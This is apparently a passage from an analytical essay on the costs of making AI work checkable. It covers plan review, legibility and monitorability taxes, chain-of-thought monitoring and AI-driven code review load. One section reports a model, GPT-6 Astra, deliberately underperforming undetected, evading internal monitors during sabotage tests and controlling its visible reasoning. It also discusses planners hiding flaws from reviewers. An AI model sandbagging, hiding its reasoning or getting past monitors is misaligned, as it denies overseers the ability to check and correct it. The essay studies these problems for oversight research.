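A programmer could write the first rule once for all customers. The others depend on the particular request, so somebody has to turn the request into expected values before the agent acts. If the agent does this itself and misreads the request, its plan and its checks will contain the same mistake, and the plan will pass. A factory test has the same weakness if its expected answers come from a simulation of the faulty design.

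A person or a separate model can write the expected values from the original request without seeing the plan, and a program can then compare them with the plan's values. This would leave the AI judge with fewer decisions. Neither He and colleagues nor Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tried this, although the specification's list of requirements would be a natural place to start.

### What these experiments did not test

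None of these experiments used a long plan for real work. The longest plan in He and colleagues' study had four main steps, Han and colleagues' judges read at most eight actions, and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked people to finish each review in about five minutes. A plan to change a city's water treatment would fill many pages and take a year or more to carry out, and its reviewers might not see the result of a mistake for months.

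The studies also did not test a planner that knew more than its reviewers and was trying to get a bad plan accepted. Chen and colleagues wrote their accounts from templates, and Han and colleagues used errors planted by a program. GPT-5 is a much stronger planner than GPT-3.5-turbo, but it was answering questions that a patient person could check with a web browser. The results therefore do little to settle whether a capable planner could hide a serious flaw, which Wentworth and Christiano disagree about.

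None of these studies compared the same plans with and without observables, trip levels and prepared responses. The closest feature tested was the new display's list of assumptions. Participants said they liked the list and wanted to see more of the alternatives the agent had not tried, but the study did not measure the list's effect separately from that of the check marks and links.

A proper comparison would take a lot of expert time. Suppose reviewers catch 54% of faulty plans, as in the third Magentic-UI study, and adding the six entries would raise this to 74%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, researchers would need about 86 reviews of faulty plans in each format, compared with 24 in that study. They would need a similar number of reviews of sound plans to measure false alarms, for a total of about 344. At three hours each, the reviews would take more than 1,000 hours,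 and longer if each expert reviewed several plans, because one person's judgements tend to be alike.

When a planner is stronger than its reviewers, researchers may not be able to tell which of its plans are faulty either. They could ask the planner to hide a flaw in some of its plans and to record each flaw before the review begins. They would then know about at least those flaws, and could measure how often reviewers catch a flaw that the planner has tried to conceal. They would still have to judge whether flaws hidden on request resemble those the planner would hide for its own reasons or those it has not noticed.

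## What checkability costs

Even if the six entries did turn out to catch more faulty plans, using them would have drawbacks. For chips, the drawback is fairly easy to state, since a scan chain adds roughly 10% to the area. Making AI work checkable reduces its accuracy and takes more computing and more of reviewers' time, and the people who bear these burdens are often not the ones who benefit.

### The legibility tax

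In 2024 Jan Hendrik Kirchner and five colleagues trained a language model to solve school maths problems in a way that a smaller model could check. In their *prover–verifier game*, the prover writes a solution and the verifier estimates the probability that the answer is right. The prover earns reward in its helpful role for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in its sneaky role for wrong solutions that do. The verifier trains on solutions from both roles, so it should become harder to fool, and the helpful prover should learn to write correct solutions that the verifier can tell apart from wrong ones.

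*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that Kirchner's model reached 60% accuracy, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be correct. Kirchner's team called this loss the *legibility tax*.

Whether the tax is worth paying depends on how many wrong answers the checker catches. Suppose that nobody can check the ordinary model's answers, and that the checker accepts all of the legible model's correct ones. Out of 100 problems:

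| | Right answers the user gets | Wrong answers the user gets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, no check | 80 | 20 |
| Legible model, checker catches half the errors | 60 | 20 |
| Legible model, checker catches 90% of the errors | 60 | 4 |

If the checker catches only half the errors, the user loses 20 right answers and gains nothing. If it catches 90%, the legible model is better when a wrong answer does more than 1.25 times as much harm as a right answer does good. That is probably true of a drug dose, but not of a first draft that someone will rewrite.

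### Solving first and explaining afterwards

Kim and Lee suspected that the loss came from giving one model two jobs, so they divided the work. A *solver* learns only to get the right answer. A *translator* then rewrites the solution in a form that the verifier can follow, and loses reward if it changes the final answer. A sneaky translator writes convincing arguments for wrong answers. It receives the correct answer so that it can argue for a different one without solving the problem.

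They prove that if this game reaches a point where neither side can do better, three things are true. The translator keeps all the solver's answers, the verifier accepts every correct solution the translator writes, and no argument for a wrong answer gets past the verifier. Training only approximates that state, but the accuracy figures on 1,024 test problems are striking:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
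| Model before training | 9.6% |
| Solver alone | 57.0% |
| Solver followed by translator | 56.9% |
| Kim and Lee's version of the older method | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, and its solutions generally became shorter and more structured. In the second round, the sneaky translator needed more training to find arguments that fooled the verifier, which suggests that the verifier had improved.

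This is weak evidence about current systems. The solver and translator started from Llama 2, a 2023 model with 7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), and the verifier had 1.5 billion. Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the solutions easier to check. A preliminary trial with a verifier of 0.5 billion parameters improved legibility only a little, so the verifier probably needs some minimum level of ability.

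The comparison with the older method may also make the new one look better than it is. Kirchner's model lost a quarter of its correct answers, while Kim and Lee's version of the same approach lost about three-fifths. Kim and Lee note that their single model wrote its proof without working through the problem first, which may account for much of the loss.

Applying this method to plans raises two further problems. Training requires known correct answers, and a city's water plan has no established correct answer. The translator is also only required to preserve the answer, not the reasoning behind it. This is harmless in mathematics, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on where it came from. But if a planner chose a supplier for a bad reason, a translator could keep the choice and give a good reason for it without being dishonest.

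### Paying for readable reasoning

A reviewer who wants the planner's own reasons can read its written chain of thought, or give the job to a *monitor*, a separate AI model that checks the text for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes 13 tests of how well this works. In almost every setting, a monitor that read the chain of thought did much better than one that saw only the model's actions and final answers. Models that reasoned for longer were easier to monitor.

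OpenAI then trained a family of models, the largest with about a hundred times as much pretraining computation as the smallest. Larger models do more processing for each word they write, so more of their reasoning can happen without appearing in the text. A smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger one that reasons briefly, and it is easier to monitor. But it uses more computing, and the larger model would be slightly more capable if it used that much too. OpenAI calls this extra computing and lost capability a *monitorability tax*. It trained each model only once, measured capability only in maths, science and coding, and did not count the time users would spend waiting for slower answers.

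The trade-off between capability and monitorability can vary a lot between models. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found only a weak link between the two in small models. In one of them, they tended to move in opposite directions on maths problems but together on coding. Another became highly monitorable after it was trained to follow instructions, but its performance fell substantially.

Newer designs reduce the computing needed for unreadable reasoning. A *looped transformer* passes its intermediate results through the same block of layers several times before it writes anything. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model ...*, reports studies in which such models matched standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing. Hidden reasoning is also harder for competitors to copy, which gives a company another reason to prefer it.

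OpenAI used this technique in part of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, but says it limited its use to keep the reasoning legible. Several of the safety experts Kahn spoke to worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent, because other companies might go further.

OpenAI acknowledged when it released Astra in September 2026 that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra is better at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information. In tests that pushed it to evade monitors, Astra deliberately underperformed without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors when asked to carry out sabotage. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages inside ordinary-looking text.

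OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests that told the model to evade monitoring. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. OpenAI presents this as evidence of better behaviour, which it may be, but a model that reveals less in its chain of thought might also receive fewer flags. OpenAI now monitors all external use of Astra that involves tools, at what it calls a "significant compute cost".

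Keeping AI models checkable is likely to require greater sacrifices in the future. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and colleagues, 2026) examines how much OpenAI's models can do without writing out their reasoning and how well they can control what they write. Models that predict text better can do more without written reasoning, and some changes of architecture have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase their control over what they write. Both measures are imperfect proxies for monitorability, but the paper concludes that models will become harder to monitor as they grow more intelligent. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI as saying that GPT-6.2 Astra evades this kind of monitoring better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests.

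Training may recover some of the loss. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra training stage that rewards a model when its chain of thought carries information about its output. The reward doesn't come from a monitor, so the model doesn't learn to satisfy one. They tried it on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, in one case because training had shortened it and in another because the model had trained against a monitor. Monitoring improved in all three, although a monitor can predict what a model will do from its chain of thought without learning why.

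Checkability could also slow developers down. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants companies to agree on a limit to how well their models predict text, and to go beyond it only after meeting a concrete goal for safety monitoring. Companies use different data and split text into units differently, so their scores may be hard to compare. A company that waited would also lose ground to any competitor that went ahead.

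### Authors, reviewers and the cost of checking

An author works out the structure of an argument once, but every reader who wants to check it has to reconstruct that structure from the text. Ma (2026) argues in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation and Verification* that this used to be tolerable in science because writing a plausible paper took so much work that few people produced bad ones. AI has made plausible papers easy to write without making them comparably easier to check.

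Ma proposes that authors supply a *blueprint* with each paper, a diagram that links each claim to its evidence and assumptions. A reviewer can then check one claim and its support without reading everything else, and attach an objection to it. Software can warn about simple problems, such as a claim that the author marked as supported but linked to no support. Ma suggests research proposals, which are already close to plans, as an early use.

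Suppose a blueprint takes 12 hours to write and saves each reader 2 hours. It saves time overall if more than six people read it. A popular paper easily has that many readers, but a plan might have only three reviewers. The blueprint can still be worthwhile if an AI planner writes it, because an hour of the AI's work costs far less than an hour of a reviewer's.

Ma has built a prototype but has not yet tested whether it saves reviewers time. Ma acknowledges that an AI system can generate a plausible blueprint as easily as a plausible paper, and that an author can hide the difficult part of an argument inside one large box. Journals might also demand blueprints, giving authors more work without reducing reviewers' workload.

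Software companies already have a lot of AI-generated work to check. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The measure was the number of *pull requests*, proposed changes to the code that colleagues normally review, that each engineer got into the company's software. The company reached the target in about ten months. The total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of pull requests that received each kind of review changed as follows:

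| Kind of review | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Automated review by AI | about 19% | about 84% |

For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were 310 at the end. The number that received a written human comment rose from 39 to about 65, while the number that received none roughly quadrupled, from 61 to about 245.

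He, Agarwal and colleagues found no sudden fall in quality, and the share of pull requests that undid earlier changes declined slightly. But such measures can miss unnoticed bugs and code that will be hard to maintain, and the study covers only one company.

Keeping up the old standard of review might not have taken much more time. Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Academia x Industry*, cite a 2019 study in which 5,928 Microsoft developers spent about 5% of their working time reviewing code. If that held at this company, doubling each developer's output would raise the share to 10%. If review time also grew with the size of a typical change, which rose from 35 lines to 61, the share would reach about 17%. By this rough estimate, review would have taken another 5% to 12% of working time, which seems moderate for doubled output. The company set its target in finished changes, regardless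 of how deeply they were reviewed, so managers could report success without setting aside that time.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined tens of thousands of pull requests per quarter in public AI research projects and found that human review generally declined as signs of automation increased. AI-written changes were typically reviewed at a rate about 8 percentage points lower than other changes. That gap disappeared after adjusting for who contributed the changes, so it may reflect the habits of the most prolific contributors more than any special treatment of AI code. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), based on interviews with 24 developers who review a lot of code, describes fatigue that can lead to shallow or skipped reviews.

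Some AI work may be hard to review however much time people have. Lee, Zhang and colleagues at Meta and two universities discuss AI systems that earn reward only for chip designs that function correctly and score well on power, speed and area. That reward does not steer the system towards layouts that engineers know. Reviewers usually trace the reasons for a design and compare it with familiar ones, and this method fails when a correct design follows no recognisable pattern. The paper is an opinion paper and does not measure how often this happens.

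A company could accept only familiar designs, but it would then give up any better unfamiliar ones, just as rejecting hard-to-check plans can rule out better plans. Lee and colleagues instead want engineers to build more comprehensive checks and produce summaries that explain unfamiliar designs. Chip design has an advantage because software can already prove that two versions of a circuit behave identically. Lee and colleagues also report many cases in which people use AI to generate both a design and its tests, although good practice is to develop the two separately so that they don't share a mistake.

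### When a test point pays for itself

Suppose that a plan has a 5% chance of containing a hidden fault. The fault costs $10 million if people find it late and $1 million if they find it early. A test point costs $100,000, and if there is no fault it has a 10% chance of stopping the work anyway, at a cost of $500,000. Its average value depends on how often it detects a real fault:

| | Detects 80% of faults | Detects 30% of faults |
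|---|---|---|
| Saving from early detection (5% × detection × $9 million) | $360,000 | $135,000 |
| Cost of the test point | −$100,000 | −$100,000 |
| Cost of false stops (95% × 10% × $500,000) | −$47,500 | −$47,500 |
| Average gain or loss | +$212,500 | −$12,500 |

The test point breaks even at a detection rate of about 33%. Reviewers of finished AI work in the third Magentic-UI study caught 54% of wrong answers, and at that rate the test point would gain about $95,000. The people who could read plans but not change them rejected only 14% of the flawed ones, and at that rate it would lose about $85,000. At 80% detection, the test point is worthwhile only if the chance of a fault is above about 2%.

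An organisation that could not survive a $10 million loss might reasonably pay more than these averages suggest, because at 80% detection the test point cuts the chance of that loss from 5% to 1%.

The party that pays for the test point may also gain little from it. If a contractor's liability is capped at $2 million, early detection saves the contractor only $1 million per fault, or $40,000 on average if the test point catches 80% of faults. The test point and its false stops cost $147,500, so the contractor will leave it out unless the client requires it and pays for it.

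An AI planner could make test points much cheaper, but putting one at every step could still lose money. Suppose that the plan has 20 steps and the 5% risk is spread evenly among them. Each test point then guards against a 0.25% chance of a fault and saves an average of $18,000. Even if automation cut the cost of a test point from $100,000 to $1,000, false stops would cost an average of about $50,000 per step, more than the test point saves. The plan would also have an 88% chance of at least one false stop. A test point would be worthwhile only if it stopped sound work less than about 3.4% of the time. A planner whose test points are less accurate than that should use them only at the few steps that carry most of the risk.
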